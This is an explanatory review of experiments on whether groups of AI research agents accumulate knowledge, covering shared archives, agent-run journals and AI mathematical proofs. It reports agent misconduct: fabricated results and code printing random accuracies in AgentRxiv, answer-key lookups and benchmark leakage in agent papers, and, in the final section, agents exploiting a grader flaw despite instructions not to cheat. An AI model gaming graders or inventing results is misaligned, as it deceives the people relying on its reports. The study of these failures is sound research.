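Before the runs, the researchers divided each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 specific claims. Each task ran three times, for 300 ticks each time. After each run, a separate AI agent used the archive and experimental records to write three reports of about 8,000 words each. GPT-5.5 graded each report three times against the list of claims, counting a claim only if the report both stated it and supported it with evidence. A run credited with an average of 8 out of 11 claims across its nine gradings would score 73%.

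The automated grading seems reliable. One of the planning paper's authors graded six reports without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed with GPT-5.5's majority verdict on 64 of 66 claims.

Du and Chung compared the Station with two systems that have more central direction. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, a root agent assigns work to other agents. AI Scientist-v2 follows fixed stages, and a central controller decides which branches of a tree of experiments to explore. The table shows the average share of claims that each system recovered.

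| System | Planning | Shared patterns | Memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 75.8% | 70.4% | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 15.4% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Gemini | 18.2% | 32.4% | 11.1% | 20.6% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Claude | 19.2% | 32.4% | 0% | 17.2% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with GPT | 6.1% | 37.0% | 0% | 14.4% |

Some of the findings may have been in the models' training data. The planning paper appeared in April 2025, and the training data of at least one model runs to January 2026. But the other systems used the same families of models and recovered far less, and the models did not produce most of the findings when asked directly. Chung, one of the Station's designers, also co-wrote the planning paper, so he knew what the agents were supposed to find. But the Station also won by a wide margin on the other two papers, which he had no part in.

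### Findings that depend on earlier ones

The agents did best on findings they could reach directly and worst on several that required further steps. The next table breaks the results down by kind of finding and includes reports that covered only the first 100 ticks.

| Kind of finding | Claims | After 100 ticks | After 300 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: the network's activity reveals its future moves | 4 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
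| Planning: how plans form and change | 4 | 52.8% | 63.9% |
| Planning: altering the activity changes the plan | 3 | 63.0% | 60.5% |
| Shared patterns: they exist | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Shared patterns: they carry over to other continuations of a text | 4 | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Shared patterns: they help to predict or generate text | 4 | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Memory: gradual forgetting in linear networks | 3 | 51.9% | 60.5% |
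| Memory: abrupt forgetting in nonlinear networks | 3 | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Memory: storing more inputs or keeping them longer | 4 | 43.5% | 53.7% |

The task on shared patterns is the clearest example. Agents nearly always found the patterns and usually showed that they carried over to new continuations, but seldom went on to use them to predict or generate text. In the planning task, agents could read the network's intended moves from its activity but never discovered that it plans both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

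A different problem appeared in the memory task. Nobody gave the agents a score, but many of them treated the network's memory performance, which they could measure, as one. They worked on improving it and paid less attention to how the network forgets. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is best.

The agents were also poor judges of what was worth studying. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of their research proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, gave 18 of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5, and commented that they focused too much on minor details.

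### Little progress after the founders

The Station's results give little sign that later generations of agents built on the archive to get further than the founders. Agents cannot leave before they are 90 ticks old, and their successors then spend 20 ticks in isolation, so after 100 ticks the archive contained only the founders' papers. Reports based on the work up to that point already recovered 61.2% of the claims. Over the next 200 ticks, when newcomers could read everything the founders had published, the average rose to 62.7%, a smaller change than the usual variation between runs.

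On the only measure available, accumulation largely stopped within one generation. The later agents may still have discovered things that were not in the original papers, and in the easiest categories they had almost no room to improve.

Some findings disappeared from later reports. In one run, the reports after 100 ticks contained 59% of the claims about abrupt forgetting. After 300 ticks, no run's reports averaged more than 15%. The archive keeps accepted papers, so the earlier work was probably still there, but the agent that wrote the final reports may have left it out in favour of newer results. A complete archive prevents one kind of copying loss, but a reader who summarises it can still leave findings out.

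### Making agents persist

Du and Chung expected agents to abandon difficult questions too soon, so they added two mechanisms to the original Station. The first is a supervisor, a GPT agent that has already published a paper. Its main job is to hold the other agents to their own plans. Each agent submits a proposal and commits to it for at least 60 ticks, and the supervisor rejects almost every request to switch before then. The supervisor may no longer run experiments or publish, and may not suggest research topics.

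The other mechanism is a compulsory review every 50 ticks. GPT-5.5 takes an agent's place for three turns, assesses its work as an outside expert would, and gives it advice. It might ask whether the agent has only made small changes to the leading method, or which assumptions nobody in the Station has questioned.

Without these mechanisms, recovery on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The agents still found that they could read plans from the network's activity, but they were less likely to use this to change the network's behaviour. The average project lasted 55.5 ticks instead of 67.0.

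In the full Station, agents followed 71.7% of the reviews with experiments that deepened or checked their existing work. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they ran such experiments at other times. Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together, so we don't know which mattered more, and they tested this on one task, with three runs per condition.

These results are consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that Claude agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. The Station's agents had to keep working on a question, but they chose the question and could investigate it however they liked.

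### Whether the archive made the difference

The supervisor and the reviews explain only part of the Station's lead. Without them, its agents still recovered three times as many claims on the planning task as the best competing system. A larger budget does not explain the rest. After 100 ticks of that task, the Station's agents had produced 3.2 to 3.5 million output tokens, used at most 30 hours of experiments, and recovered 72.4% of the claims. Codex Multiagent-v2 produced 3.3 to 4.3 million tokens, used at least 50 hours, and recovered 6.1%.

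The comparison does not isolate the effect of the shared literature on the Station's gains. The Station combined models from three companies, while each competitor relied on one model. The systems also organized research differently, and an unsuitable early choice seems to have held the competitors back in the planning task. Du and Chung therefore do not attribute the gains to decentralization.

The agents in Codex Multiagent-v2 also had a shared record. They were instructed to keep a common register of approaches, with the results and remaining gaps of each, and to exchange ideas after working independently. The comparison is therefore between two groups that share information in different ways.

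Du and Chung did not run the Station without its shared channels or give a single agent the whole budget, so some of the progress that looks cultural may come from agents building on their own results. In one example they describe, an agent had developed a way to analyse how the network keeps track of walls. After a review, it applied the same method to the boxes and learned more about planning. Their account mentions no other agent's paper.

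Citations would not settle the matter either. The supervisor requires every proposal to cite at least five papers from the archive, if there are that many, so an agent may cite a paper it has no real use for. A better test would be to trace a specific method through the agents' dialogues, which Du and Chung have published.

By the core criteria, the Station's agents clearly change their methods and preserve the results. They also improve, at least in that they recover findings experts valued. The evidence for social learning is weaker, because nobody has measured how much the agents depended on one another's papers. The evidence for repeated improvement is weakest, because the average hardly rose after the founders.

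### Two questions without an answer key

Rediscovery tests can only measure whether agents find what people already know. Du and Chung therefore ran the Station once on each of two questions for which they had no reference paper. They read the results, picked those that looked promising and tested them further, so people did some of the selection.

One question concerned subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from apparently unrelated data. For example, if a model that likes cats writes lists of numbers, a second model that trains on those lists may come to like cats too. The agents used a form of training that adds small adjustable parts to a model's layers, and they found that the preference spread best when these parts were medium-sized. Human researchers had independently reported the same result. A later analysis found that the pattern disappears with enough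 data and a suitable learning rate for each size, so both groups had mistaken an effect of their settings for something more general.

The agents also found that the preference spread much better when they trained only the first half of the layers. With large adjustable parts in every layer, the second model chose cats 4.4% of the time, slightly less often than before training. When only the first half of the layers had these parts, it chose cats 30.2% of the time. Du and Chung repeated the experiment with eagles, owls, bears and dragonflies, and it worked for all of them. They believe this finding is new.

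The other question was why models that interpret images sometimes describe things that aren't there. The agents found that halving the output of certain components in the last two layers raised the number of correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. On 1,000 new examples, the same model gained only 0.8 points. The agents had probably selected a change that happened to suit the 40 examples. The idea had some merit, though, since three other models improved by 1.2, 3.7 and 12.7 points. Although the agents had no score for the research as a whole, the small test they used along the way still exaggerated their success.

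### Artifacts that outlive their authors

The Station's agents had a research question, but those in *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, have no assigned goal. They live on a grid, where they gather and trade energy, talk to each other, reproduce and eventually die. They can also write texts, which the researchers call artifacts. These remain after their authors die, and other agents can read, change or extend them.

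The agents' language models don't learn during a run, so a population can accumulate knowledge only through what its members leave behind. As one agent wrote, "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." The researchers also give agents lasting personality traits to keep their behaviour varied, which might reduce crowding among agents that run on the same model.

The researchers built an AI Anthropologist to make sense of the resulting mass of text. It uses language models to label what agents do, examine how groups form and analyse how artifacts develop. It works from the records and does not influence the world, unlike the Station's reviewer, which affects what the agents do next by deciding which papers enter the archive.

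The populations developed cooperative norms, a division of labour and attempts at government. Their artifacts formed branching lineages, in which new texts built on older ones. The researchers consider these "consistent with cumulative cultural processes" and conclude that lasting artifacts support more complex behaviour and culture. Populations developed differently from run to run, and the researchers traced the differences to particular inventions and forms of organization.

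*TerraLingua*'s requirements for cumulative culture resemble the core criteria but add accurate transmission. Lasting texts almost guarantee this, since agents don't have to remember or retell them. The branching lineages are evidence of repeated change, but agents on the same model tend to write alike, so a resemblance between two texts doesn't prove that one descended from the other, as was also true on EinsteinArena. Showing that the changes were beneficial is much harder, because a set of laws might grow from three rules to thirty without anyone obeying them.

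A language model is not well placed to settle this. It may mistake a long, elaborate text for a complex one, or rate an idea as novel because the wording is unusual. If it resembles the models that wrote the artifacts, it may also favor the same kinds of text they do. The researchers cite evidence that such judges often agree with human preferences, but a text that people like is not necessarily useful to the agents. GPT-5.5 had a much easier task in the Station study, where it only had to check whether a report supported specific claims.

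Agents need energy to survive, so the world has a natural measure of improvement. If an artifact contains useful knowledge, agents that read it should gather more energy or live longer than similar agents that did not. Researchers could also delete all the artifacts halfway through a run and see whether the next generation does worse. If it did equally well, this would suggest that the population had accumulated writing but little knowledge that helped it survive.

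### A memory that decays

Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, reduced the set-up to three agents, a message system and a shared store of texts. The agents work in cycles and start each one with no memory of earlier cycles. They are instructed to explore, play and continue their work, but are not told what the work is.

The store gradually destroys its contents by garbling letters and digits. The chance of damage depends on how many cycles ago an agent wrote the text:

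chance of damage = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (age − 10)))

This is about 3% after three cycles and 50% after ten. When it passes 95%, after about 16 cycles, the system deletes the text. An idea can therefore last longer only if agents keep reading it and writing it down again.

Jones and Hauert ran ten groups for 100 cycles each, using models from Moonshot, Google and, in half the groups, Anthropic. The agents invented worlds and myths, and each group wrote as much text as a novel. To find out what lasted, the researchers looked for names, phrases and invented words that a group used at least ten times over 20 or more cycles, with no gap longer than ten cycles. They set aside terms that appeared in more than one group, since the models might tend to produce these anyway. Some of the remaining names lasted for almost an entire run, many times longer than any single text could last. Invented words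 rarely lasted more than a few dozen cycles.

The researchers also compared the order of themes in each group's writing with 100 shuffled versions of the same text. In all ten groups, sequences of themes recurred more in the original than in the shuffled versions at gaps of over 15 cycles. This rules out one kind of chance pattern, but it doesn't show who took themes from whom.

These groups meet the criteria of change and social learning, because agents without memory took up earlier agents' ideas and altered them. But a myth about an imaginary city has no task at which it could improve. In this respect, the lasting names resemble fashions in human first names. Jones and Hauert do not claim that such ideas improve. They use the anthropologist Dan Sperber's idea of culture, in which people reconstruct what they receive instead of copying it exactly, and the ideas that survive this process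 become stable.

The way the agents stored their texts could have improved measurably. In groups that kept adding to a few long entries, 38 to 52% of the text that agents read from the store was damaged. The share was 5 to 18% in groups that wrote new entries each cycle and labelled them with the cycle number. If agents had learned the better method from their predecessors and then refined it, that would be a small case of cumulative culture. But each agent's instructions included the cycle number, so any agent could have thought of using it as a label on its own.

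A growing vocabulary is not evidence of growing knowledge either. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that groups of language models kept using new words while the variety of meanings in their text levelled off. Human writing on the same topics was more varied in both vocabulary and meaning. Jones and Hauert's groups also repeated much longer sequences of themes than the human books used for comparison, so some of what looks like a lasting tradition may be repetition.

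It is also unclear whether the decay affected the result. Jones and Hauert suspect that it forced agents to keep renewing what mattered, but all their groups had the same rate of decay. They plan to vary the rate and include groups whose texts never decay. They also suggest leaving detailed instructions for a specific task in the store, to measure whether later agents do the task better than earlier ones.

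## A society of 936 AI scientists and its comparison with human papers

The Station's archive usually served six agents at a time, but a preprint server, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, can serve hundreds. In November 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and their colleagues described a community of 936 agents that had shared one for twelve weeks. Schmidgall had co-designed a much smaller server, AgentRxiv, in March 2025. The AgentRxiv experiments included a direct test of whether agents benefit from earlier papers.

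### AgentRxiv

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, connected small teams of agents, which they call laboratories, to a shared server. Each laboratory read earlier papers, ran experiments and wrote its own paper. The agents ran on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed. They searched for prompts and reasoning procedures that would help a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, answer the 500 questions in the MATH-500 mathematics test.

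One laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row, reading five of its own earlier papers and five by human authors before each one. GPT-4o mini's best score on a 500-question test rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. When Schmidgall and Moor removed the laboratory's own papers and left only the human ones, progress nearly stopped after about ten papers and the score stayed below 74%. The difference of at least 22 questions is good evidence of a ratchet, but weaker evidence of culture, because the laboratory was learning from itself, like an agent with a notebook.

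Three laboratories that could read each other's papers reached 79.8%. But they wrote 120 papers and cost $280, compared with 40 papers and $92 for a single laboratory, so it is fairer to compare them with several laboratories that worked separately. Schmidgall and Moor ran three more separate laboratories, which averaged 77.4%. The best of the four separate laboratories therefore scored at least 78.2%, and the connected group beat it by at most 1.6 points, or eight questions. The connected group reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the first laboratory needed 23. But if each of the three connected laboratories had written seven papers by then, the group had written 21 in total, so sharing saved time but hardly any work.

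The best method from the first laboratory had the model follow several lines of reasoning and combine the answers according to its confidence. It also raised GPT-4o mini's scores on three other tests, by between 2.5 and 7.7 points. But the gain depended heavily on the model. Across five models, it raised the average MATH-500 score by only one point, from 82.3% to 83.3%. Schmidgall and Moor describe the agents' better discoveries as mostly variations on existing algorithms.

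Many of the papers were unreliable. When an experiment crashed, an automatic repair step sometimes deleted the core of the code, or replaced it with code that printed plausible accuracies from a random number generator. In other cases the code was intact but failed to run, and the agents made up results for the paper. Schmidgall and Moor suspect the system encouraged this, because it scored several drafts and kept the best, and a draft with better results probably scored higher. They had to check the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy.

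### Twelve weeks and 35 laboratories

The larger study, *A Society of AI Scientists*, comes from many universities and alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. Torres (2026) reports in issue *No. 036* of a newsletter about AI and scientific practice that 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data. The agents also exchanged 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

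*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a community of AI agents that grew from one laboratory to five and then 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, and the rules left the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of their experiments trained or examined open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, small enough for other agents to repeat the work. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. This prevents an agent from simply inventing a result while writing the paper, as AgentRxiv's agents sometimes did.

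### Corrections and negative results

Maier reports that in the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours. Human scientists also catch mistakes before they publish, but usually in private, so we can't say whether agents do it more often. Because the agents' corrections were public, any agent that had read the original claim could learn that it was wrong.

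Agents also published many failures. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Once the community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, agents cited both equally often. A record of failures can save later agents from repeating them, which is why several of the smaller agent teams kept lists of failed ideas.

The record only helps if it describes failures correctly, but in 68% of 552 abstracts with null results, the agents treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. Suppose an experiment finds that a training method improves accuracy by three points, with a margin of error of five. The method may be useless, or it may help by as much as eight points. If the agent writes in its abstract that the method has no effect, every later agent could abandon it.

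Some failures had nothing to do with the hypothesis. In one case Maier describes, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends a service too many requests, and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

### Why reviewers need to run the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as editors and referees. By Maier's figures, its 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, less than four cents each.

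Most of these reviews came from referees who read only the text. In a test, such referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half the drafts are broken, an objection therefore raises the chance that a draft is broken from 50% to just 52% (11/21). The agent editor said the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The corrected versions stated their limitations openly, and the referees treated those statements as flaws.

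When the journal ran out of credit and the referees stopped working, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead, and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Reading the code was a better method than refereeing only the papers, because a referee who saw only the papers would have had little chance of noticing any of these problems.

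The warning also spread. A hundred seconds after the editor posted it, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Major criticisms overturned the paper's headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. The referees, who saw only the text, evidently had some sense of what mattered, since their major criticisms were two and a half times as likely as their minor ones to overturn the conclusion. But without running the scripts, nobody could tell which major criticisms would do so.

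Checking results by running code has limits too. Agents who audited their colleagues' work recalculated headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This confirms that the authors copied and calculated their numbers correctly, but the output files would pass the same audit if a script had replaced failures with correct answers. An auditor has to read the experiment's code or repeat the experiment to find that problem.

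Many of the agents ran on the same family of models, so reviewers often shared the authors' blind spots. Torres describes another agent-run server, MoltJournal, which chooses reviewers from different model families where possible to reduce this problem.

### Ratings against human preprints

To compare the agents with human scientists, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues matched 202 agent papers with 202 human preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models rated the full texts on a 10-point scale without seeing who had written them. Maier reports these differences:

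| Quality | Agents' average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. So the procedure may have improved research where it was used, but there is little sign that it spread through the shared server. Good practices rarely spread between the textile firms near Mumbai either. But the later laboratories had less time to adopt the procedure, and different people set them up.

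The high marks for rigour may also reflect how the papers were written. Like the journal's unreliable referees, the Gemini models read only text. They rated the agents' claims as better matched to the evidence than human claims, while the agents' own journal found overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. Both findings could be true if human preprints overclaim even more. But in a separate check, all 21 configurations of text-only judges failed a test with scrambled text, which a competent judge should easily tell from a real paper.

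### What scientists thought of AI ideas

A large survey gives another reason to doubt the novelty scores. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 language models propose hypotheses based on the puzzles in recent preprints, and asked the preprints' authors to rate them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers. Each received five AI hypotheses about their own topic and rated their novelty, feasibility and probability on a scale from 1 to 9, as well as their own willingness to pursue them.

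Bao and colleagues then gave the same task to language models. The models' ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any of these questions. The models also favoured AI ideas. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. DeepSeek-R1's averages were 7.30 and 6.20. If the Gemini models that compared the preprints had a similar bias, the agents' true deficit in novelty would be larger than 0.39. We can't tell how much larger, because judging a full paper differs from judging a hypothesis of a few lines.

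The survey does not establish that human ideas are more novel, because scientists rated only AI hypotheses and knew they came from AI. Expert ratings of novelty also agree only weakly with each other. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) randomly split expert ratings of 98 research proposals into two halves and found that the average novelty scores had a correlation of only 0.26, or about 0.42 after adjusting for the small number of ratings. A difference of a few tenths of a point in novelty therefore means little, whoever gives the rating.

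Human and AI hypotheses differed most clearly in how often they were null hypotheses, which predict that an effect is absent. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors proposed one, none of the models did. The agents in the society still reported many negative results, because an agent can expect an effect, test for it and report that it found none. Recognizing in advance that a widely accepted effect might not exist is much harder.

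Older models without explicit reasoning tended to propose similar hypotheses, but the reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as those of human authors. A lack of variety in the models' first ideas therefore does not fully explain why groups of agents converge. The AI scientists also preferred safe ideas, giving a hypothesis's probability more than twice as much weight as its novelty when choosing what to pursue.

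### Continual learning

The largest research topic in the society of agents was continual learning, which tries to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared the agents' 125 main studies on this topic with 166 human papers that leading conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026. Maier gives the results:

| | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
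| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a small test setting that the agents had built, but did not propose a solution. When agents and humans studied the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use. Times Higher Education's report on the study, *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026), emphasizes that the agents introduced far fewer new concepts than humans did.

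The comparison is unfair to the agents because the human papers had passed peer review at leading venues, while the agents' studies had no such filter. Suppose the conferences accepted a quarter of submissions, and 90% of the accepted papers introduced something new. In the extreme case where no rejected paper did, only 22.5% of all submissions would have introduced something new (0.9 × 0.25), hardly more than the share of the agents' studies that did.

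The extreme case is very unlikely, though, because many rejected papers also propose new methods. For fixes that beat the strongest baseline, human submissions would still be at 19% (0.76 × 0.25) even in that case, compared with 11% for the agents. Selection probably explains only part of the gap.

Incentives may explain another part of the difference. Conference reviewers look for new methods and strong results, so human authors have an incentive to provide them and to choose baselines they can beat. The agents earned as much credit for a careful negative result as for a positive one. Human science as a whole is also more repetitive than its best conference papers. For example, the biomedical abstracts mostly linked pairs of chemicals already known to be related. A better control would be all human preprints on continual learning from the same twelve weeks, including those that no conference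 accepted.

### What a random citation baseline tests

If agents build on one another's work, we would expect long chains of papers, each citing the one before. Claims about long chains need a comparison with a shuffled network, and Maier reports that the chains in the society of agents were no deeper than this random baseline would predict. The comparison therefore gives no sign of unusual accumulation.

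A small example shows how such a test works. Suppose four papers appear one after another, and each later one cites a single earlier paper. The second can cite only the first, the third has two choices and the fourth has three, so there are six possible networks. If the authors choose at random, all six are equally likely:

| Longest chain | Number of networks | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 link (all three later papers cite the first) | 1 | 17% |
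| 2 links | 4 | 67% |
| 3 links (each paper cites the one just before it) | 1 | 17% |

The random average is two links. A chain of three would appear by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence of steady accumulation. The test is much more powerful with hundreds of papers, because chains far longer than the random average would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Such chains would suggest that agents tended to extend the newest work instead of returning to the same few early papers.

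The test can also miss real accumulation. Suppose the third paper cites the first and the fourth improves a method from the second. The longest chain has two links, the same as the random average, yet the fourth paper could not exist without the second. Random and careful citation can produce networks of the same shape, so one has to read the papers to tell which citations mattered.

A paper that combines results from ten separate lines of work also adds no more depth than one that extends a single result. Agents may have learned from chat messages or downloaded code without citing anything. When hundreds of agents work at the same time, they can't cite papers the others are still writing. A baseline that ignored this would produce longer chains than the agents could have achieved.

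The test therefore found no evidence of deep accumulation. Treating that as proof that nothing accumulated would repeat a mistake that many of the agents' own abstracts made with their null results. Running the same test on human papers in a young field would help. If their citation chains also looked random, the test could not distinguish agents from people. Because the archive is public, researchers could also follow particular methods through the code and check whether later versions worked better.

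### Visible scores and shared results

Maier reports that in controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. This is the study's clearest finding about sharing, because the researchers changed what agents could see and observed the effect. The fully connected groups in the remedy game did the same.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a larger community designed to avoid this. It cites a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. In the paper's Research City, which has about ten thousand agents, a few hundred lead investigators write proposals to compete for computing time. Laboratories present their results at periodic conferences, so they have time to test different approaches before everyone sees which one is ahead. Some lead investigators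 are assigned to avoid what others are doing, and some to try to refute published results.

The first results include a case in which one laboratory built on another's finding. The first laboratory found that a language model trained slightly better if it started from a smaller trained model. Its paper left open whether the computation used to train the small model should count. A second laboratory rebuilt the experiment, counted that computation and found an advantage more than twice as large, enough to reach the same quality with about 30% less computation. Other laboratories that tested the claim did not all agree.

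The human "mayor" of Research City helped to connect these papers by writing each new call for proposals in response to what the laboratories had published, although no one told the second laboratory to repeat the experiment. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared Research City with agents that have the same computing budget but no institutions. They cite a smaller experiment in which 16 agents with lead investigators, review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on an equal budget.

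### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

While the society of agents was producing few new concepts, other AI systems were solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. It proved a version in which a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) notes that the company followed this in October with a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, whose possible existence had long been an obstacle in number theory, do not exist.

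On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed a day later that every step was valid, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

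These proofs needed new ideas as well as a great deal of calculation. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he had planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, one of them new, and guided Claude to the right place to try it. From then on, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", with dozens of steps that astonished him.

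The low novelty of the 936 studies therefore does not reflect a general limit on what AI can discover. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that a weakness measured in one model is evidence only about that model at that date. The tasks also differed. Mathematicians had already decided that these problems mattered, and Lean can check whether a proof is valid. Agents that study continual learning have to decide for themselves which new concepts are worth introducing, and no program can check whether they chose well.

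### How much the provers shared

Agents shared extensively in the Navier–Stokes project. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once, and that agents could message others in their group. Work on the problem took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

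At least one later result in the project built on an earlier one. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and proved that the equations can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result to start from.

The groups worked on different versions of the problem and took different approaches. Later, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the proof had received insights this way. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, one of the researchers told Metz that their role was "like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups".

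This arrangement resembles the partly connected groups in the remedy game, which explored separately before they combined their discoveries. But people decided when to exchange ideas, and OpenAI did not report a run in which the groups did not share their insights. The successful group used other agents' results, but we don't know whether it could have succeeded without them.

Ideas from outside the company may have contributed too. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two famous problems, and such a rumour is itself useful information. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to make fluids break down under a rough outside force. With help from Claude and Codex, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University extended it to smooth forces for several equations, including the Euler equations. Buckmaster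 has questioned whether their private Codex sessions informed OpenAI's work. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of this work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

Claude agents had worked together on an earlier step toward the Riemann hypothesis. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the problem. Claude failed, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie where the hypothesis puts all of them, raising the proven share from about 42%. According to Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, one agent coordinated the work and launched others sixty times. A record published by Anthropic shows that one of these agents did its visible thinking in note files while others acted as referees. A coordinator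 gave these agents their work, whereas the society of agents had a server that everyone could read.

The known exchange of ideas behind the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis took place mainly between Alpöge and Claude, and through publication. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the timeline in Alpöge's announcement begins with a result OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with the generalized hypothesis on November 16. An AI-generated result from OpenAI seems to have been a starting point for a proof at its main rival within six weeks. That would be a striking case of accumulation, and it happened through the same public channel that human mathematicians use.

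People may find it harder to take the next step. Computers can copy and check the 17 million lines without losing anything, but Torres says no one yet understands the proof. Four days after the proof's release, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to make it readable for people and to study the new mathematics in it.

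## When the channel spreads what scores well but is wrong

A ratchet keeps whatever scores well under its selection rule. If the rule is a program that accepts only valid proofs, as Lean did for the Riemann hypothesis, a group accumulates valid proofs. If the program also accepts some invalid ones, the group keeps those too, and later agents start from them. Invalid solutions may even have an advantage, because they often take less work and so reach the channel first.

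### A hundred agents and a flawed grader

In *Import AI 472*, Clark summarizes a 2026 case study in which six Google DeepMind researchers examined how a large group of agents would collaborate on mathematics. They gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 problems, ranging from simple ones to unsolved conjectures, and used an automatic grader to check the answers. The agents shared a bulletin board, private messages and a library of every accepted solution. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned them that the grader would detect any attempt.

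In the first 57 minutes, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the other 34. Easy problems are usually solved first, so the pace should have slowed. Instead, the average time per problem fell from about 92 seconds to 48. That would look like a breakthrough on a chart of the score, but a sudden acceleration on the hardest problems is a good reason to read the solutions.

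The library did much of the spreading. Agents that searched it for good techniques found the invalid solutions and learned from those instead, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Response | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw | 9% |
| Hesitated at first, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
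| Never noticed | 62% |

Most of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw therefore objected to it. The 14 that used it could still claim the remaining problems, because the first accepted solution closed a problem to everyone else. Some honest agents gave up on real proofs after cheats had repeatedly beaten them to a problem. Others saw invalid solutions enter the library without penalty and concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff.

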